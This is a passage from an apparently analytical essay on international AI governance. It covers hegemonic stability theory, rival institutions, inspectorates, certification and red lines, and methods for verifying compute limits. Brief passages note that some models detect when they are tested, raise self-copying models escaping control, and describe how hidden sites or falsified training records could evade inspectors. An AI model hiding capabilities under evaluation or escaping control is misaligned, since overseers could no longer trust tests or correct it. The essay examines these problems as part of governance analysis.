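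The group cannot replace the United States in providing access to advanced technology. It can guarantee its members time on computers it already owns, which would keep essential services running for a while if deliveries stopped, but it has no substitute for the next generation of processors.

Members can enforce rules on the companies they buy AI from. They could put the same clause in every public contract for AI, requiring the supplier to report a serious incident to all participating governments within, say, 72 hours or lose the contract. That would give Australia or Kenya a warning that they are not guaranteed through the channel between Washington and Beijing. The clause would need no treaty or new regulator, and it would apply to Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call, whenever they took such a contract. It would not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research,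 and an American secrecy order could stop a supplier from reporting.

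## Whether cooperation needs a leading state

Middle powers that want to test models and pool contracts assume that governments can cooperate on AI without the country that has most of it. Economists and political scientists have debated that assumption since the 1970s, mainly in trade and money, which have far more history to test it against.

### Kindleberger's stabiliser

In 1973 Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian at MIT, published a history of the Great Depression that blamed much of the disaster on a lack of leadership. He argued that a stable world economy needs a country that keeps its market open when others cannot sell their goods, keeps lending abroad during a slump and rescues banks in a panic. Britain had done this before the First World War, but by 1929 it no longer could, and the United States was unwilling to take over despite having the means. An essay published by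 RIETI, a Japanese research institute, emphasizes the book's account of Europe, where no public authority covered the whole continent and no single government or central bank was able to lead it.

Kindleberger treated stability as a public good, something a country enjoys whether or not it helped to provide it. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, set out the logic. A small or medium-sized country knows that its own contribution will hardly change the result, so it is tempted to leave the work to others. If every country is that size, they all do the same and there is too little stability. Only a country big enough to benefit even if it provides all the stability itself will do so regardless of what others do. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". Political scientists call such a country a hegemon.

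Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner put more weight on security. Open trade may make every country richer, but some gain more than others, and a government may refuse a bargain that strengthens a rival. A dominant state has less reason to worry about this, and it can reward or threaten the others until they join. Their account fits AI better than Kindleberger's. Washington and Beijing would both benefit from fewer accidents, but each suspects that the other would gain more from any agreement to prevent them.

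All three men predicted in the 1970s that American decline would make the world economy less open and less stable. Webb and Krasner tested this about fifteen years later. The American share of the rich countries' combined output had fallen from 58 percent in 1953 to 40 percent in 1970, yet trade had kept growing faster than output, and the system had survived unstable oil prices and exchange rates. This counts against the theory but does not refute it. The American share had stopped falling and was still 40 percent in 1986, so the world economy may have stayed open because it still had a leading state.

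### Keohane's answer

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted that American power had helped build the post-war economic institutions, but argued that they need not decay when that power declines, because institutions are "easier to maintain than to create".

Keohane's argument starts with two neighbours. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, and both are better off. The economist Ronald Coase had shown that such bargains work without a regulator if the legal framework is clear, both sides have full information and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane pointed out that none of these conditions holds between governments. In his view, governments build institutions to supply part of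 what is missing. A standing body saves them from renegotiating the basic rules each time. It also ties issues together, so a government that cheats on one can lose on several.

Robert Keohane thought cooperation between states depended most on information, and he compared governments to people buying used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offers less for both, so owners of good cars keep them, and sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. Governments likewise discount promises from a partner whose decisions they cannot observe. By this reasoning, Washington's classified hacking benchmark and Beijing's closed ministries both make their own governments' promises on AI less credible.

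Repetition also helps. In the invented race between two AI developers, skipping the safety tests was the better choice because they raced only once. Suppose instead that they race again with every new model, and that skipping the tests once ends the cooperation for good. A developer that skips them gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3), so testing is the better choice as long as each round counts at least half as much as the one before it. A few players can therefore cooperate without a hegemon if they watch each other and expect to meet again. Keohane thought a small group of strong states could manage this.

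Kindleberger reviewed Keohane's book in 1986 under the title *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation*. "Inertial" fairly describes Keohane's strongest point, which concerns institutions that already exist. Keohane thought governments could also create new ones without a hegemon, but only under more demanding conditions, and most AI institutions are new or unfinished. He also warned that schemes for sharing research attract weak states with much to gain and little to give: "Without the strong states, the enterprise as a whole will fail." He did not think international institutions are good in themselves, since members can use them to shift burdens onto outsiders.

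### Rival institutions and one central body

Keohane returned to the subject in 2014, writing with Julia Morse about conflict between institutions. They called founding a rival body "competitive regime creation," a term Guey and colleagues apply to China's WAICO. One precedent is the International Renewable Energy Agency, which Germany and its partners founded in 2009, partly because they thought the older International Energy Agency neglected wind and solar power. The two agencies signed a cooperation agreement three years later, so a rival body does not always split a field. But neither Kindleberger nor Keohane in 1984 gave much attention to the possibility that two powers might each lead, with different rules.

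One remedy would be to put AI under a single organisation. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew lessons from trade and environmental agreements. A central body has political influence, as when governments kept trade measures out of environmental treaties because they feared a clash with the World Trade Organization (WTO). Separate bodies can also work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to substitute gases that strongly warm the climate, and governments did not agree to phase those down until 2016. Small states and campaign groups also save money when there is only one meeting to attend.

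However, central bodies are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent, while the 125 parties to the talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. A single organisation also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure would affect everything it covers. Strict rules deter powerful countries from joining, and loosening the rules enough to bring them in makes the rules less effective. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and recommended watching whether the existing bodies learn to coordinate before creating a central one.

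They also raised a broader doubt, that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which had American support from the start, "may have simply manifested state power in institutional form". If so, some of the success that Keohane credits to institutions was due to the hegemon that backed them.

### Who would pay for a monitoring system

Whether Kindleberger or Keohane is right can depend on cost, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system could track large AI training runs around the world and warn governments about dangerous ones. Its benefits are worth 100: 75 to the United States, 15 to China and 10 to everyone else, roughly in line with their shares of computing power. Governments pay only if they get back more than they put in.

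| Situation | Value to the US | Value to China | Value to the rest | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US is interested | 75 | 15 | 10 | 60 | The US pays alone and still gains 15 |
| The US loses interest | 30 | 15 | 10 | 60 | The system fails, since all together value it at 55 |
| A better design cuts the cost | 30, but stays out | 15 | 10 | 20 | China and the rest can pay, and gain 5 between them |

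When the United States is interested, the others have no reason to contribute, because the system will exist anyway. When it loses interest, no division of the cost can save the system, but a cheaper design can, such as one that relies on records data centres already keep. Even that design leaves only a small surplus. Neither China nor the rest would pay its cost of 20 alone, so they have to agree on a split, such as 12 and 8. If negotiating the split costs them more than 5, they are better off doing nothing. "The rest" are also some 190 governments, each of which would prefer the others to pay. Keohane's institutions help by making the split cheap to negotiate.

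The example leaves out a great deal, above all that the absent state may own what the system is meant to monitor. Three-quarters of the computing power is in the United States, so a system denied access there would cover only the remaining quarter. If the benefits shrink in proportion, China and the rest get about 6 instead of 25, and even the cheap version is not worth building. A better design can make up for missing American funding, but not for lack of access to American data centres.

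The calculations also leave out Gilpin and Krasner's point that a country may mind a rival gaining more, because they include only what each country gains. They are based on the assumption that the United States only declines to pay, when it could also threaten those who take part. They are too pessimistic in one respect, because they treat each country as a single decision-maker. An American developer could let foreign monitors in unless its own government forbade it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed Macron's Paris Call when the US government did not.

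### Three agreements the United States left or blocked

The United States has walked away from enough agreements to provide some evidence. Three of them show fairly well what the others can keep.

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact, in February 2016, and President Trump withdrew from it in January 2017. The pact could not then take effect, because unless all twelve ratified, it needed members with 85 percent of the group's combined output, and the United States alone had about 60 percent. The other eleven, with Japan prominent among them, signed a new version in March 2018 that took effect later that year. They kept most of the text but suspended 22 provisions, many of which American negotiators had demanded, such as longer protection for certain medicines. They also changed the rules so that six ratifications would bring the pact into force, whatever the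 size of the economies. Britain joined in 2024. The eleven lost the American market, the main attraction for countries such as Vietnam, and the pact's share of the world economy fell from nearly 40 percent to about 13 percent.

The United States stayed in the WTO but disabled its appeals court. The court had seven seats and needed three judges to hear a case. From 2017 Washington blocked every appointment, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers, and by December 2019 fewer than three remained. Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the court cannot hear the appeal. In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, using a clause already in the WTO's rules. Japan and Britain joined later. The first award under this arrangement, in December 2022,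 dealt with Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe.

The substitute works for countries that accept it, but it cannot bind the United States, which disabled the WTO's appeals court. When WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, the United States appealed to that court in January 2023, so the rulings have had no legal force.

The 2015 Paris climate agreement shows how keeping a leading state in can weaken an agreement's terms. According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a strict treaty, so they chose a system of national pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, which a president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States left in November 2020, returned three months later under Joe Biden and left again in January 2026. No other country followed it in 2020, and the cycle of pledges and reports continued.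 But the first Trump administration refused to pay the remaining $2 billion of a $3 billion American pledge to the main UN climate fund, and the terms written to suit Washington stayed as weak as before. The agreement has been easy to maintain partly because it demands so little. All but about a dozen countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges.

These cases support Keohane's argument that cooperation can survive without a leading state, since in each one the remaining governments carried on with a text or procedure they already had. They also support Kindleberger's argument that something is lost when the leader leaves, because nobody replaced the American market, American money or American acceptance of rulings against the United States. The cases suggest that negotiators should avoid making an agreement's entry into force or its court depend on one country, and should avoid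 weakening the terms for a government that may leave anyway.

### Where AI differs

The remaining governments in those cases had much more to work with than governments have in AI. The Pacific countries had a finished treaty, and the WTO's members had decades of case law. For frontier models, governments have declarations, a voluntary code and a few testing institutes, so they would first have to create most of the arrangements they want to maintain.

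Partial cooperation is also worth less. Eleven countries that cut tariffs get most of the benefit of trading with one another, and every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids helps a little. A dangerous model is different, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster however careful the others are. (This matters less for harms such as biased hiring software, where a country can protect its own citizens.)

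Having so few frontier developers should help cooperation, since a small group can watch one another more easily, but nearly all of them answer to two governments. AI also meets two conditions, either of which makes central institutions for new technologies hard to build, as Cihon and colleagues noted. A few states have much larger stakes than the rest, and companies know far more than governments do.

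AI may also develop too quickly for treaties to keep up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If a treaty on frontier models had taken eleven years and entered into force today, negotiations would have begun before modern chatbots existed, and its rules would have been written for different technology. Fast progress also weakens the reasons to cooperate. If a government thinks the next model could give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to value future cooperation, and the threat of losing that cooperation stops working.

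Verification may be the hardest part. An exporter notices a new tariff at the border, and scientists can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, but outsiders cannot see when a developer skips a safety test. If cheating in the repeated race between two developers is discovered one round late, the cheat gains 1 in each of two rounds before the losses begin. Testing is then the better choice only if each round counts at least 71 percent as much as the one before, up from 50 percent without the delay. Longer delays raise the figure further. Monitoring therefore affects whether honest developers have reason to keep testing, as well as catching cheats.

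### The argument from crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the obstacles to cooperation are too large for ordinary diplomacy. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspectors who look at confidential model weights and training methods. Other governments want access to the technology more than they want rules for it, and companies hold most of the information. According to the paper, rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation.

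They cite the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as a precedent because it led to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. They then compare three other crises in detail.

| Crisis | International result | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Financial Stability Board, stricter capital rules for banks | All major economies suffered together, experts understood the cause, and central banks and the G20 already existed |
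| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Clearer norms on attacking hospitals, but little else | Technical experts coordinated quickly, but no international body had authority |
| COVID-19 | A weak agreement on pandemics | Governments disputed the origin, blamed each other and competed for vaccines |

The scale of the harm from a crisis does not predict the response. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and the COVID-19 pandemic killed over 7 million people by the official count. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results when a crisis has an obvious cause, hurts all the major powers about equally, and occurs in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. They therefore want governments to prepare draft agreements and emergency powers in advance. They do not want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best".

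The paper contains several of the objections to its own argument. A crisis usually produces rules, but they may be bad. After the 2008 crash, rich countries wrote most of the new financial rules, and poorer countries that had suffered from the crash had little say. The chance to make rules is also short, because attention moves on. Climate change has caused many disasters without producing commitments that match the problem.

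Their most successful case, the response to the 2008 financial crisis, is weaker evidence than it looks that cooperation can work without a leading state. That year the US Federal Reserve lent dollars to fourteen foreign central banks, and President George W. Bush invited the G20's leaders to their first summit. The institutions mattered, but the United States was using them to do roughly what Kindleberger said a stabiliser should do.

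An AI crisis might easily resemble the pandemic more than the financial crash. If criminals attacked hospitals with a downloaded open-weight model, governments would probably argue for months about who was to blame. Banks can recover from a crash, but some AI crises would leave little to negotiate about afterwards, because nobody can recall an engineered pathogen or a model that has copied itself beyond anyone's control.

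Governments can also break a deadlock without a crisis. The 2016 deal to phase down the gases that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals, which Wilkinson and colleagues use as an example of a useful draft agreement, took years of preparation but no sudden disaster. In AI, the break-ins by models in the summer of 2026 fell well short of a catastrophe, yet by the end of September six companies had signed the White House Accord, and Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a warning channel. Neither arrangement is binding, so they do not contradict the paper's claim about enforceable rules, but they suggest that governments can take smaller steps after less serious incidents.

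A crisis could also make the leading state less willing to cooperate. In June 2026 Washington cut off allies, along with everyone else, from Anthropic's best models, and Britain is the only foreign government known to have received a private briefing on the cryptographic weaknesses. A bigger emergency would give Washington a stronger reason to control the technology alone and explain its decisions later.

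## Designs for new international AI institutions

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have draft agreements ready before a crisis, and many drafts already exist. Most copy institutions from other fields, such as nuclear inspection, aviation safety or particle physics. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, António Guterres asked states to set up a framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

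| Design | Who must join | What it checks | Who enforces it | Could it start without Washington? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | The US, China and the countries that make chips | Chips, data centres, training runs | Member governments, acting on inspectors' reports | Only as a pilot |
| Certification of countries | Several large markets | Whether each country supervises its own developers | Members' customs and market regulators | Yes, but members would struggle to use it against American models |
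| Joint laboratory | Countries with money, researchers and chips | Its own research | Its governing council | Yes, on American chips |
| Short list of prohibitions | Both AI powers and as many others as possible | Whether anyone builds or does the forbidden thing | Each government at home, perhaps with an independent body | The text could, but it would not bind most frontier developers |

### Inspectors for AI

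OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known early proposal in May 2023. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most capable AI systems. The new body would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power.

States accept IAEA inspections in exchange for civilian nuclear technology, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains, and the agency's board can refer a country that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council. Inspectors can count centrifuges and look for traces of fissile material, but an AI model's capabilities leave no comparable physical evidence. The exchange would not work well for AI either, because the United States already has the technology that an AI agency would offer.

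Most drafts therefore count computing power instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is the strictest detailed draft. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would move their AI chips into monitored buildings, and chips would stay switched off if inspectors could not tell what they were being used for. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises a milder plan by Robinson (2025), in which the UN would convene an International AI Agency and the two powers would negotiate a first version by 2028. One candidate to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General also wants AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

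An AI inspectorate would most likely fail because a great power refused to admit inspectors, or shielded itself from sanctions after they reported. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states with a Security Council veto can protect themselves and their allies from sanctions, and that North Korea left the nuclear treaty in 2003. The United States and China both have a veto. Trump has rejected calls to slow frontier development, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as the German Marshall Fund notes. Without access to the United States, inspectors would miss most of the world's computing power. Britain, Canada and Japan could still open a few data centres to each other's inspectors to test whether the inspection equipment works.

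### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether each government properly supervises its AI developers. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips.

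Aviation already works roughly like this. A UN agency audits national aviation regulators, and individual governments impose the consequences. When American officials downgraded Mexico's regulator in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of those countries. A 2021 IMF study estimated that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP.

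Harack has since led a study of how governments could verify compliance with rules on AI. Certification would require such verification. Tran proposes the newest variation on the idea, in which individual middle powers would certify AI for rivals without a central organisation.

The EU and a few partners could start certifying countries now. But the United States would fail an honest audit, because it has no federal law requiring developers to test frontier models. Members would then have to block American models that their own banks and hospitals use, or make an exception. The money-laundering precedent suggests they would make an exception. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force's assessors gave the United States their lowest mark for identifying who really owns companies, but the Task Force never put it on a list of countries with weak controls. If the United States were exempt, China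 would have little reason to respect the certificates.

### A joint laboratory

In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded CERN in the 1950s under a convention that excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. A shared AI laboratory appeals to governments because it does not require them to inspect one another.

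Some later versions would pool research on safety or science. Europe's pilot, RAISE, began in November 2025 with about €107 million. Other versions would build frontier models jointly, perhaps as the only body allowed to do so. Belfield's version is one of four linked institutions that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. It is a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, so it could not start without the US government.

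An international laboratory for frontier AI, modeled on CERN, would probably run out of money before other problems stopped it. CERN's members pay about $1.5 billion a year, less than what five American technology companies together spend in a day. CERN's subject is also easier, because publishing particle physics takes no customers away from companies. An AI laboratory that published everything would give dangerous capabilities to anyone who wanted them. If it kept its results secret, members would argue over who could use them. Middle powers would do better to give a laboratory work that companies neglect, such as building the devices that inspectors would need and testing them against attack.

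### A short list of prohibitions

Governments could also leave most AI alone and prohibit a few things. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed such "red lines", including bans on models that copy themselves without permission or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, developers would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their models will not cross these lines.

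The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. On its website, *red lines*, the campaign urges governments to reach an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, they have not reached one. According to the encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines*, the organisers also want an independent body to implement the agreement, but the letter does not demand any specific line. This made the letter easier to sign but left governments to agree on the lines themselves.

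Banning a use of AI poses different problems from banning a capability. A government can promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons because it controls its own forces, though outsiders would struggle to check the promise. But a developer may not know until training is over that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. A ban on that capability would therefore have to specify who must be told and whether the developer may keep the weights.

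If a red-lines treaty on AI fails, the most likely reason is vague wording that every government can accept because it changes nothing. If the wording is clear, the most important countries may refuse to join. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A red-lines treaty could likewise come into force without binding the United States or China, although its members could at least refuse to buy models that crossed a red line.

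### What inspectors could verify

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two tasks, checking that a developer's declared computing was what the developer claimed and checking that there was no undeclared computing. The paper describes six methods, of which three use technology (security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters) and three use people (whistleblowers, interviews and spies). Governments could set up whistleblower programmes now, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

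**Counting chips** is the most advanced part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. New chips are easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the advanced processors and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. A count would miss stolen or smuggled chips, and it leaves out the consumer graphics cards that somebody might combine instead. An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is.

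**Observing data centres** works well for big sites. A site with 10,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's leading processor in 2023, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible from space. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if the owner tried to hide them. Monitoring is simpler once inspectors know about a site. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the entrances, to stop chips leaving or arriving unrecorded, as highly feasible within two years.

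**Declaring training runs** would require developers to keep records that inspectors can test by repeating parts of the work. If a developer has falsified 5 percent of the segments in its record, inspectors who repeat 60 random segments on trusted machines have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false segment (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and a dishonest developer might design false data that passes the test. Researchers have not solved either problem well enough for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that metering on chips and cryptographic proof of training do not yet meet the standard governments would need. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development. Even perfect records of declared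 runs would not reveal a run on undeclared chips.

**Inspecting models** is the most direct way to check for danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says these evaluators will have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. That should reveal far more than a test of the finished product, but it depends on the company's goodwill, and no Chinese official could rely on an evaluator invited by an American company. Tests also miss abilities that appear only after further training or with better tools, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Baker and colleagues also point out that proving a model scored below a limit does not show that the limit was set correctly.

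### Why limits on computing power age

The computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, two years later. The table shows how long this smaller training run would take on hidden sites of different sizes, if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

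| Years later | Operations needed | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 16 months | 13 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 80 days | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 days | 13 days | 134 days |

At first, only a site large enough for satellites to find could train the model within a year. After two years, a site that satellites would probably miss could train it in under three months, and after three years, a few containers could do it that quickly too. Inspectors must then search tens of thousands of places instead of roughly a thousand, even though the dangerous ability has not changed.

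These figures may be too alarming. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so someone working in a container might not get the full sixfold gain. On the other hand, the calculation assumes the same chips, and newer ones are faster.

The problem seems to have already arrived. Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above that level, even with no limits on its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use a great deal of it.

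Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold for large developers tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says the higher threshold left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. If progress is sixfold a year, the lower threshold offsets only about 15 months of it.

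Supporters of a treaty noticed the implication at once. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one user called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing power. Another replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much computing power dangerous abilities need. The reply is right, but nobody outside the companies has the figures, and the estimate of how much computing power those abilities need would still fall each year.

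### Thresholds based on capability, company size or research

Regulators could measure the model instead of the effort that went into it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A developer would stop at each limit until it could understand and monitor its models better. Pretraining loss is available early and, unlike ordinary tests, does not max out.

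Kaplan's main objection is that a limit on pretraining loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse at little cost, since customers do not pay for a low loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

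Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. The tests are harder to cheat, because a developer that makes its model look weak may lose customers. But they come after training, when thieves can already steal the model. Countries would also have to agree on how to run them.

A threshold based on company size can be applied without testing models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that rules should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, whichever models they train. This would cover models that a company never sells and exempt universities and start-ups. It would miss a small company with an efficient method, or a criminal who adapts a downloaded model. Size thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved sixfold each year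 and chip prices stayed constant, a training run that cost $100 million would cost under $3 million two years later.

Another approach limits how companies divide their computing power between tasks. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to publish how much of their computing goes to customers, safety and making models more capable, and independent auditors to check the figures. They concede that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. In a newsletter post on the same plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The cap does not depend on how efficient training runs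 are. Someone must still decide which research counts as making models more capable, and work on reinforcement learning may well serve both safety and capability.

### The case against new institutions

Treaties take a long time to become effective. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in 1953 and it opened in 1957, which was quick. But its board did not approve a stronger model agreement for finding undeclared sites until 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. A threshold in an AI treaty would need to fall by a factor of six each year to keep covering the same capabilities. One solution is to copy the treaty on the ozone layer, whose members can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone without new ratifications. Governments may hesitate to give an AI body that much power, particularly if it could vote to shut their data centres.

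Established companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning that race, and asks why the industry should police itself. A limit on training could preserve the leader's position. McCandlish answers that a threshold of 10²⁵ would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic trains more efficiently. That is some evidence of good faith, though a rich company can afford the paperwork more easily than its challengers.

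International rules can also favour countries that are already ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states with nuclear weapons and bars all other members from acquiring them, which is a large part of why India never signed. A worldwide cap on training would leave the United States and China with the best models and stop Brazil and India from catching up. Those countries would reasonably ask for access to the leaders' models in return, and after the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they would want more than a promise of access.

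The most serious objection is that an effective institution could itself become dangerous. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches for AI chips. Whoever controlled the switches could shut down a rival's economy, or threaten to do so to force obedience. A laboratory with a monopoly on the most capable models would hold even more power. Baker and colleagues suggest overseeing only large clusters, keeping developers' secrets from the inspectors, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If both Washington and Beijing had to approve a shutdown, neither could use the switch against the other, but the agency could not use it against either country without that country's consent.
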